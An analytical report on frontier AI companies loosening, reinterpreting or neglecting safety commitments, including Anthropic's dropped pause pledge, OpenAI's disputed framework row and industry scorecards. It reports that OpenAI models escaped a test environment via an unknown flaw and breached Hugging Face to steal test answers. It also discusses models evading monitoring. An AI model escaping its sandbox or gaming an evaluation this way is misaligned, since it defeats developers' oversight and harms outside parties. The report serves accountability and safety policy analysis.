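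Another reason was that governments had done little. Anthropic wrote that policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth, and that discussion of safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". The last reason was that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which judged in a report that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

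These reasons are not equally strong. Ambiguous evidence explains why the thresholds failed to convince governments, but not why Anthropic could not pause, because the company says it applied the safeguards anyway when the evidence was ambiguous. The case for removing the pledge depends on the other two reasons. If the requirements are out of reach and no government will impose them on everyone, a company that keeps its pledge has to stop while others continue. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company felt stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

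Williams and Freund report another argument, that the old policy gave Anthropic's staff an incentive not to find that a model had crossed a high threshold, because that finding would have forced the company to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. This is a weakness in any promise that a company both makes and judges. Outside judges would also have removed much of the incentive, but version 3.0 requires them only in narrow circumstances.

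Mowshowitz draws the opposite lesson from Anthropic's history. The company had treated its commitments as hard, though not impossible, to break, and by its own account this had produced better safeguards and spread the idea to others. In Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic gave up the feature that had made the policy work. Anthropic answers that ASL-3 was a demanding but reachable target, and that the Roadmap will include more like it.

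### The people who relied on the pledge

The most serious complaint is that Anthropic let people believe it was firmly committed to pausing. Oliver Habryka, who runs a forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. When the first edition was in force, a critic objected that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy.

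Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, alleged that Anthropic and its staff had used this impression to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more open to strict regulation. He thought it plausible that the impression had also helped Anthropic raise money from safety-minded investors, but could not confirm this.

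Ruben Bloom, another critic, described a pattern in Anthropic's reassurances. He said that in 2022 Anthropic employees told him to worry less because the company would not push the frontier of AI abilities, and that when this stopped being true, the reassurance became the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Thomas conceded much of this. He wrote that much of the first version, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than version 3.0 does. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. He said the policy had "definitely played some role" in recruitment, but that talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more.

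He disagreed about regulation. He thought the aim had been to show that if-then rules worked, so that governments would write them into law. In his view, precise thresholds had proved very hard to set years in advance, and it was better to learn that from a voluntary policy than from a bad law.

Hubinger replied that he had only said where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Thomas agrees that critics have taken the exchange out of context, and Hubinger is right if his words are read literally. But the critic had asked when Anthropic would "actually pause", and describing the lines answers that question only if they don't move.

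Most of the evidence that people relied on the pledge is testimony, much of it from people who already distrusted the company. It doesn't show how many people took a job or withheld criticism because of the pledge. Thomas's concession is stronger evidence because he had nothing to gain by making it.

The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, and Mowshowitz says almost nobody wants the company to keep a senseless promise just because it made one. Both want Anthropic to accept that it broke its word and to lose some trust as a result. They think that if companies can revise a commitment without consequences, the next one will be worth less to everybody.

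### Was it a broken promise?

The policy's rules permitted the change. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document and had already revised it three times. Mowshowitz notes, however, that the first edition set a stricter standard for changing commitments than the company eventually applied.

Anthropic also had a competitor clause that it chose not to use. The clause would have let it lower its safeguards only if it pointed to a rival's conduct, acknowledged the danger from AI systems including its own, and lobbied for regulation. Rewriting the policy required none of these steps. Version 3.0 keeps part of the lobbying requirement, since some Risk Reports must describe Anthropic's efforts to encourage regulation. Williams and Freund think the company should already be pushing harder for regulation, since it blames the change on a lack of collective action.

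They were less troubled than others by the loss of the pledge, partly because the competitor clause had always made it conditional. But the pledge would still have restrained Anthropic if its rivals were careful or if it reached a threshold first. Mowshowitz stresses that the old clause was for emergencies caused by someone else, while Anthropic is now prepared to cross the thresholds first.

Many people foresaw the change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, says he never believed in the policy at all. Hubinger, however, had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would eventually force Anthropic to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on whether this would happen, and by April 2026 the market probability was near zero.

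This weakens the complaint of anyone who read the policy closely and took the pause to be certain. It also counts against Anthropic, because the company says it recognised from the start that the highest levels might be impossible to reach alone. Anthropic bet wrongly that governments would act, but it already knew the requirements were difficult. It knew more about this than the people relying on the pledge, and Williams and Freund fault it for failing to correct those people's impression.

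Williams and Freund prefer that Anthropic dropped the pledge and explained why. In their view, Anthropic would have fallen behind if it had kept the pledge and paused. If it had kept the pledge and invoked the competitor clause when the time came, it would have been tempted to understate the risk it was adding. Their first reaction to the change was negative, but it became more positive as they studied the Roadmap and the Risk Reports. Mowshowitz also thinks announcing the change in advance was far better than silently breaking the pledge later.

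Anthropic's openness about the change helps people deciding whether to trust or join the company after February 2026. It doesn't help those who took jobs there in 2024, and it came late for those who joined in 2025. During 2025 Anthropic published two editions of its policy that still contained the pledge, while its staff were discussing a replacement. The board approved the new policy only shortly before publication, so Anthropic had no final decision to announce earlier, but it could have told outsiders that the pledge was under review. Anthropic did not hide what it was doing in February, but it still broke a promise that it had encouraged people to rely on, even if the promise was a bad one.

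Williams and Freund also worry that the many companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's could now cite its example to weaken their own promises without adding any of the new reporting.

### The threshold arrives in November

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, and on 2 December 2026 its policy page still listed version 3.4, dated 8 July, as the latest. Version 3.1 stated explicitly that Anthropic remained free to pause in any circumstances, and version 3.2 let its Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an external review. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel weapons. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made a redaction, but requires only 200 employees, rather than all staff with regular clearance, to see a complete Risk Report.

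The threshold for AI research has needed the most revision. Version 3.1 clarified that it refers to a doubling in the rate of AI progress, not in the productivity of researchers. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. At double that rate, one year would bring two ninefold gains, which multiply to an 81-fold gain.

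In version 3.4, the company also clarified that it will not treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools make progress much faster than it would be without them but the overall pace is steady or slowing. The threshold is meant to identify the start of a runaway process in which AI improves AI ever faster.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to a private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking that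 the models had not crossed the threshold by then. The dispute illustrates Anthropic's point about ambiguous thresholds.

On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what its current models had done. The declaration appeared in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. When Anthropic published version 3.0, Chris Painter of METR had worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger builds up slowly without any single moment causing alarm, because there was no longer a set point at which development would stop.

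The threshold descends from one in the old policy, AI R&D-5, which a model would have crossed if it could dramatically accelerate AI development. Anthropic has changed the definition too often for anyone to be sure that the old version would have applied in November. If it had applied, the company would have had to pause unless it had safeguards stronger than ASL-3.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to carry out the plans in the last row of the table and report on them. It is less clear whether external review has become mandatory. Review is required only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic says its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not.

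In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost to itself. At the end of November, the company stopped the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and delayed its next large training run. Amodei (2026) presented such steps as voluntary in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

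## What other rollbacks have there been, announced and quiet?

Anthropic has loosened a promise to pause, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to stop unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. The institute's outside reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" and thought the changes had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

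Anthropic removed its pledge, while OpenAI retained a promise to halt, though its competitor clause could loosen it. Google DeepMind's and Meta's 2025 frameworks made their promises depend on what rivals did. In its main recommendations, the institute asks Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their changes to pause commitments but asks nothing similar of OpenAI or Meta, which suggests that the case against those two is weaker.

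Axios pointed out in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its worries. This matters more for the reviewers' grades than for the finding about pledges, which anyone can check against the companies' texts.

The companies usually cite competition as the reason for such changes. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that each would do so only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. In effect, a pledge to stop unilaterally has become a conditional offer that doesn't require a company to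 do anything until its rivals accept.

### Risks that OpenAI no longer tracks

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to measure four tracked categories of risk before release: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and a model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the April 2025 edition. It also made nuclear and radiological weapons a "research category", which it studies without setting a threshold, and did the same with most of what it had called autonomy.

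OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and cause harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it could not fully study the nuclear danger outside a classified setting, because the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified. Persuasion did not fit the criteria. OpenAI said it would address persuasion by banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations, and that much of the solution had to come from society.

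OpenAI made the change publicly and listed it in its change log. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported it the next day under a headline about mass manipulation and disinformation. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that covering persuasion was one of the best things about the first edition, because other companies' frameworks did not. He also rejected the general approach of defending only against dangers that someone can describe in detail.

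OpenAI's explanation follows from its definition of severe harm, which counts only mass casualties or enormous economic damage. A model that slowly distorted an election might do great damage without meeting that definition. Unlike a tracked category, a ban on political campaigning governs what customers may do and gives the company no reason to withhold a dangerously persuasive model. Google DeepMind has since added manipulation to its own framework, so such a framework can evidently cover it.

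### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018, after employees protested its work on drone imagery for the Pentagon, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violates international norms. On 4 February 2025, the company published new AI principles without the list, and journalists noticed the omission. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework, the edition with the loose competitor clause, has the same date on the company's *Frontier Safety* page.

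Google executives explained the new principles by pointing to a global competition for AI leadership. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. But the old pledge had never prevented such work. In 2018, Google said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Competition may be a reason to do more of that work, but it does not by itself explain why Google had to drop its ban on weapons.

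The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also once banned military uses but reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept some limits. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, the company refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract.

### Changes that nobody announced

A few weeks after President Trump took office in 2025, Anthropic deleted from its website several of the commitments it had made at the White House in 2023. These included pledges to share information about managing AI risks and to do research on bias and discrimination, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. A pledge about AI-generated sexual images stayed up. Anthropic did not announce the deletion, but the Midas Project, a group that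 monitors AI companies' policies, spotted it within about a week.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, then said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). If so, removing them from the website was not a full rollback. Anthropic had made the promises to the government in a document it could not edit, and they were to last until regulation replaced them. But when a company stops displaying a promise, everyone, including its own new employees, can forget it more easily, and Clark spoke only after the watchdog had complained.

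OpenAI also left a change out of the change log for its April 2025 framework. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned versions of its models, which are given extra training for a particular purpose. Under the new text, testers should match their methods to the access an attacker would have, for example by fine-tuning a model whose weights the company plans to release. This is a defensible way to save effort, but it narrows the commitment.

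### The disputed row in OpenAI's framework

In February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project soon accused the company of skipping a safeguard that its framework required, and the dispute is about one row of a table.

For each threshold, the OpenAI table lists the ability, the risk of severe harm it brings, and the safeguards. The safeguards for High cybersecurity include protections "against misalignment" for large-scale use inside the company. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, perhaps by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. The safeguards column states this requirement without conditions, but in the risk column, a sentence about models that could get round OpenAI's own monitoring begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy,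 which means carrying out a long series of actions without human direction, is one of the abilities that OpenAI had moved to its research categories ten months earlier.

In its safety report for *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for a model with both abilities, and would clarify this in future editions. It did not believe the new model had long-range autonomy.

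The framework offers some support for this. OpenAI calls the safeguards "risk-specific" and tells its staff to choose them by working out how each risk could arise. If a risk requires two abilities, it might be reasonable to require a safeguard against it only once a model has both.

The critics rejected OpenAI's claim of ambiguity. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said OpenAI was claiming ambiguity "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan or update it before the release" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, and wrote that Adler had looked into OpenAI's explanation and found it unconvincing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review from before the dispute, had treated cybersecurity as the only category that triggers this kind of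 safeguard.

Another table in the framework also favours the critics. It lists arguments OpenAI can use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, including that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. Listing that argument would be odd if a model without autonomy needed no such safeguards. OpenAI could have accepted that the requirement applied and then argued in a formal report that GPT-5.3-Codex met it because the model lacked autonomy.

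However, OpenAI had little of the evidence it would have needed. It conceded that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on a version of it, against 64% for the previous model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, observed that the new model was still producing findings after tens of hours of work on difficult cybersecurity tasks. An OpenAI spokesperson said that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that the model did not show long-range autonomy.

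OpenAI also handled uncertainty inconsistently. It had classified the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, which Mowshowitz praised. He argued that it should have treated autonomy the same way. OpenAI had an incentive to avoid finding an ability that would be burdensome to admit, the same incentive that Anthropic's old policy had created.

For five months the company had been monitoring its internal models after the fact as a partial safeguard, and it saw signs that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency toward misalignment. But it admitted that such monitoring could not stop harm as it happened, and so would not have been adequate for the formal report.

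The critics' reading of the table is better, though OpenAI's is not absurd. The timing of OpenAI's explanation is harder to defend than the reading itself. If OpenAI found the wording unclear, it could have amended the framework before releasing the model. Instead, it explained what it had meant in the same document where it disclosed that the safeguards were not in place. California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI had broken the law, which OpenAI denies.

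### A second dispute, over the Critical threshold

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, broke out of a test environment through a previously unknown security flaw. They then breached Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. They reportedly worked on their own for days. OpenAI had said in February that a coding model lacked long-range autonomy. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were, since these models clearly had that autonomy.

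Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reported that several experts went further. They thought the models had reached Critical, which should have led OpenAI to halt development. When Nolan asked OpenAI about this, the company did not answer the question and said it was conducting a review.

The definition of Critical leaves room for argument here. A model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems, and Johnston himself said it was unclear whether the flaws in this case were severe enough. A model can also reach it by carrying out a new attack strategy against a well-defended target, given only a general goal. The breach looks closer to this second case, but people could disagree about whether the strategy was new or the target was well defended.

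The following month, the company announced that a different model, Astra, might be Critical. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety. Some work on Astra continued under tighter security. The framework requires a halt only until the company has "specified" safeguards that would be good enough. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had kept its promise, but it did not do so in its announcement.

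OpenAI also revealed that its monitoring had not previously covered every training or test run in which a model used tools. That supports the complaint that the company had been slow to build protections against its own models. It doesn't settle whether the February release broke the framework, because the gap was in training and testing, while the disputed row concerned large-scale internal use.

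### Two more readings that suited a release

Google's framework calls for a new evaluation when an update to a model brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, the company updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons at length before answering. Google called this "a major upgrade" in its announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. Mowshowitz complained that Google had released the update with no discussion of safety.

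Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Google gave two answers when The Midas Project asked whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had carried out further evaluations and that these supported the release.

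The following week, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card, a document describing a model and its safety tests. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) described the upgraded Deep Think as the technical foundation of the new model. Gallagher infers that Deep Think users had been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to the evaluation of an older one.

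The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. A mode that reasons for longer should beat the ordinary model anyway, so the two test scores exaggerate how much the update itself changed. If Google's later answer is right, the company may also have followed its framework without publishing the results. The promise that Gallagher quotes is only to evaluate, and outsiders cannot tell whether Google kept it if the evaluation is private.

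xAI had a much more exact rule. In August 2025, it said that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI explained that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. She replies that losing control of a model is, if anything, a greater danger when it acts on a computer than when it chats. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. A numerical threshold did not prevent the reinterpretation, but it made the problem easy to see.

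### Promises left undone

At the Seoul deadline in February 2025, xAI published a draft framework that was mostly placeholders. The complete version came six months late. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* nevertheless listed xAI by March, so a count of published frameworks can overstate how many companies had done what they promised.

Other signatories have still not published the frameworks they promised. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until June 2026, found that Z.ai had no published framework. Z.ai had signed in Seoul under its former name, Zhipu.ai, and by then was some sixteen months late. The institute also urged the French company Mistral to publish a full framework. Mistral told Axios that the institute's Index penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers can build in the safety controls they need. That is an argument about how to make models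 safe, and it does not explain why Mistral has not published the framework it promised. Meta, which has also released open-weight models, has published one.

Safety reports can also arrive too late to help a model's first users. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The company said that the release was experimental and that the report would come when the model was generally available. But by calling a release experimental, a company can postpone its report for as long as it likes while the public uses the model.

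OpenAI's promise of computing power was the most expensive of these. In July 2023, it set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. In May 2024, people familiar with the team told journalists that it had never received anything close to that share and that the company had repeatedly refused its requests. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI then broke up the team. The company could still have met the literal terms through other teams by mid-2027, when the four years ended, but outsiders had no way to measure its progress.

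*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a more recent report of this kind. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

### Who noticed, and what it cost

In these cases, companies changed the text of a commitment, interpreted it narrowly or did not do what they had said they would. None formally withdrew, and in several cases the company maintains that it kept its promise.

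| Case | Form of exit | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops persuasion from its framework | Rollback | OpenAI's change log | Public criticism |
| Google drops its pledge on weapons | Rollback | Journalists noticed the missing list | Public criticism |
| Anthropic deletes White House commitments from its website | Quiet rollback, if it was one | The Midas Project checked the site | Anthropic reaffirmed the commitments |
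| OpenAI omits tests of fine-tuned models | Quiet rollback | A former employee compared editions | Public criticism |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Alleged reinterpretation | The Midas Project read the safety report | An allegation under California law |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Alleged reinterpretation | The Midas Project questioned Google | Google said that it had done more tests |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Reinterpretation | xAI's own score exceeded its limit | Public criticism |
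| Missing Seoul frameworks | Silent non-performance | Outside groups looked for the documents | Criticism in the *AI Safety Index* |
| OpenAI's computing power | Silent non-performance | People close to the team spoke to journalists | A team leader resigned |

Outsiders detected most of these rollbacks, mostly from public documents. The Midas Project keeps a public dashboard, Watchtower, that records changes to companies' policies and apparent violations of them. The group looks for changes to web pages, compares new models' safety reports with the companies' frameworks, and writes to a company when the two don't match. This can catch a deleted paragraph within days, but it can't catch a company withholding computing power from its own researchers, which the public learned about only because insiders talked.

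The known consequences were mostly limited to criticism, which the company involved sometimes answered. OpenAI faced more serious consequences after the Hugging Face breach. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), state officials demanded its records on the intrusion, the unreleased model and its internal review. OpenAI also said that tightening its research environments had brought "great cost and delays". These consequences resulted from an attack on another company. The disputed reading in February had led to nothing comparable, and the California Attorney General's office would not say at the time whether it was investigating.

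These cases are not a representative sample of the promises companies have dropped. A watchdog can find a breach only where a company has published both a clear promise and enough information to test it, so the most open companies are the easiest to catch. Mowshowitz made this point about OpenAI, which drew an accusation partly because it had written a good rule and then admitted that it had not put the safeguards in place. Mistral had not published a framework, so it could not be accused of misreading one. The list also leaves out promises that companies kept and includes accusations that may turn out to be wrong. Ten known cases at one company and two at another would therefore be weak evidence of which had kept more of its promises.

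## What do companies do in practice, with and without a promise?

The known breaches are weak evidence of how often companies keep their promises in general. Measuring that requires checking many companies against the same list, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did for the eight White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored all sixteen signatories: seven from July 2023, eight from September 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

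### Scoring the White House commitments

The White House text does not specify what a company must do to keep each commitment, so Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the text's own phrases. The commitment to protect model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company stores its weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme for detecting insider threats, and whether it limits access to the people whose jobs require it.

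The researchers gave a company a point if they found one of its own documents, public by the end of 2024, showing that it did what the question described. They did not count leaks or press reports. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments, which also makes it easy for a company to claim that it has kept them.

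The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%.

Some of the points were easy to earn. All sixteen companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. All sixteen also described what their models could do, which a company has to do anyway to sell them. The average score for watermarking and similar ways of identifying AI-generated content was 92.2%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models got full marks by default.

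Companies scored lower on the more demanding commitments. The average score for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, was 35%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to give the AI Safety Institute access to their models.

The lowest scores were for securing model weights. Eleven companies got zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) each got two points out of three. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, which has all three points in the score table but is among the eleven zeros in the text. The 17% average fits the text, where Wang and colleagues also write that no company got full marks.

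A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. The companies had promised to protect their weights, not to describe how, and a detailed description could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Some of the sixteen companies develop few models of their own, so they have little to protect. Wang and colleagues reply that most companies could safely disclose more, since at least one company had documented each of the three practices. That is a fair criticism of the companies' openness, but it does not show how well they protect their weights.

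The scores could also be too generous. A company could earn a point by describing a security programme, whether or not it worked. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The researchers scored each company on its flagship model, whether or not the commitments strictly applied to it, so the scores are not a count of broken promises. The text for the July signers covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier, and the September text covered models more powerful than the company's own best.

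### Why did the early signers score higher?

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The two extra months are unlikely to explain the gap, because both groups signed more than fifteen months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the gap is a selection effect, because the companies that could keep the promises most easily signed first.

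Six of the seven companies that signed in July were members of the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024, and they had the six highest scores, with an average of 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection AI, was not a member. It signed on the same day as the others but scored 36.7%, the same as Adobe and Stability AI, which signed in September. Being a large frontier developer therefore seems to explain a high score better than signing early does, although a single exception can't prove it.

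Forum members' high scores are also not good evidence that the Forum made a difference, though its published guidance on safety frameworks may have helped. Large developers were more likely to join in the first place, and membership was the main way to earn one of the 30 points, which was given for taking part in a forum that shares information on risks.

A more basic limitation is that the study cannot show whether promises work, because all sixteen companies had signed and the researchers scored them only once. Suppose Alder followed 20 of the 30 practices before it signed and 21 afterwards, while Birch went from 8 to 15. A single round of scoring after they signed would give Alder 70% and Birch 50%, so Alder would seem to be the better evidence for voluntary commitments. But signing might have changed one practice at Alder and seven at Birch, or none at either if both companies would have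 improved anyway.

### The grades of summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* is more recent and uses more kinds of evidence, including news reports and safety benchmark results, which Wang and colleagues did not use. The summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The institute also surveyed the companies, and five responded. Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

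The table shows the overall grades and three of the six domains.

| Company | Overall, summer 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | D- | C- |
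| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | F |

The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+, but its table gives a C. The C is consistent with how it graded the other companies, because a C+ starts at 2.3 and OpenAI scored 2.28. OpenAI's grade dropped, but missing a C+ by 0.02 points is not strong evidence that its behaviour got worse. The institute had also added two indicators since the winter, on safety incidents and military use, and one new reviewer. Meta's rise and the fall of xAI and DeepSeek to failing grades are larger changes, though the same caution applies.

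The three domains in the table measure different things. The framework grades mainly reflect the quality of the written framework. They use indicators from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' published frameworks and last updated its ratings in July 2026. SaferAI assesses four things: how a company identifies risks, whether it turns its risk tolerance into measurable thresholds, how it plans to reduce risks, and who is responsible for overseeing this work. SaferAI gave its evidence to the institute, whose reviewers did their own grading.

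A rating of this kind shows what a company has committed to, but not whether it keeps the commitment. A company could get a high rating for a strict safeguard and then decide, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, that the safeguard does not apply to the model it is about to release.

The risk assessment grades come closer to measuring conduct, since the reviewers were meant to look at tests that companies had carried out rather than tests they had promised. None of the companies had run a controlled trial of whether its flagship model made people better at causing harm. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its own use of a model, and it said the testing was finished only after a period of broad internal use. The grades for current harms cover benchmark results, safeguards and known incidents. But the institute could not verify what companies said about themselves and had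 to assume that their official reports were true.

The five companies with published frameworks all did better on risk assessment than the four without. This could be because frameworks lead companies to test their models, or because companies that already test their models are more willing to write frameworks. The pattern is much weaker for current harms. xAI and Meta have frameworks and got an F and a D-, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have none and both got a C-. This is not decisive evidence against frameworks, because they mostly address rare catastrophes rather than the everyday harms in this domain.

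Of the four companies without frameworks, Z.ai and Mistral had promised in Seoul to publish one, while Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek were not among the sixteen companies that signed there. The two that promised scored 0.88 and 0.33 overall, and the other two scored 0.87 and 0.47. Signing seems to have made no difference, even though the index gives companies some credit for it. Four companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and three of them are Chinese and subject to different rules.

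The index's overall grades can't be used to test whether promises improve conduct, because the index gives credit for signing the Seoul commitments and the EU Code. A company that signed them without changing its conduct would still get a slightly higher grade.

### OpenAI stops training twice

Both sets of scores were complete before OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed their own work for safety reasons between August and December 2026. These were the most expensive acts of restraint on record, and it is not clear that any published promise required them.

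OpenAI's first pause, the two-week halt to reinforcement learning that it announced on 18 August, began earlier that month. On 7 August, the company had already said it was pausing some internal development because of Astra, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (2026). The Chinese news agency 财联社 pointed out in *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026) that the two weeks must have started around the time of the first announcement, so the pauses overlap and should not be counted separately.

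OpenAI said it slowed down because of the breach of Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra, which made its framework's rule on Critical models relevant. The framework may have caused part of the August pause, but OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical. The breach would have been a reason to stop even without a framework.

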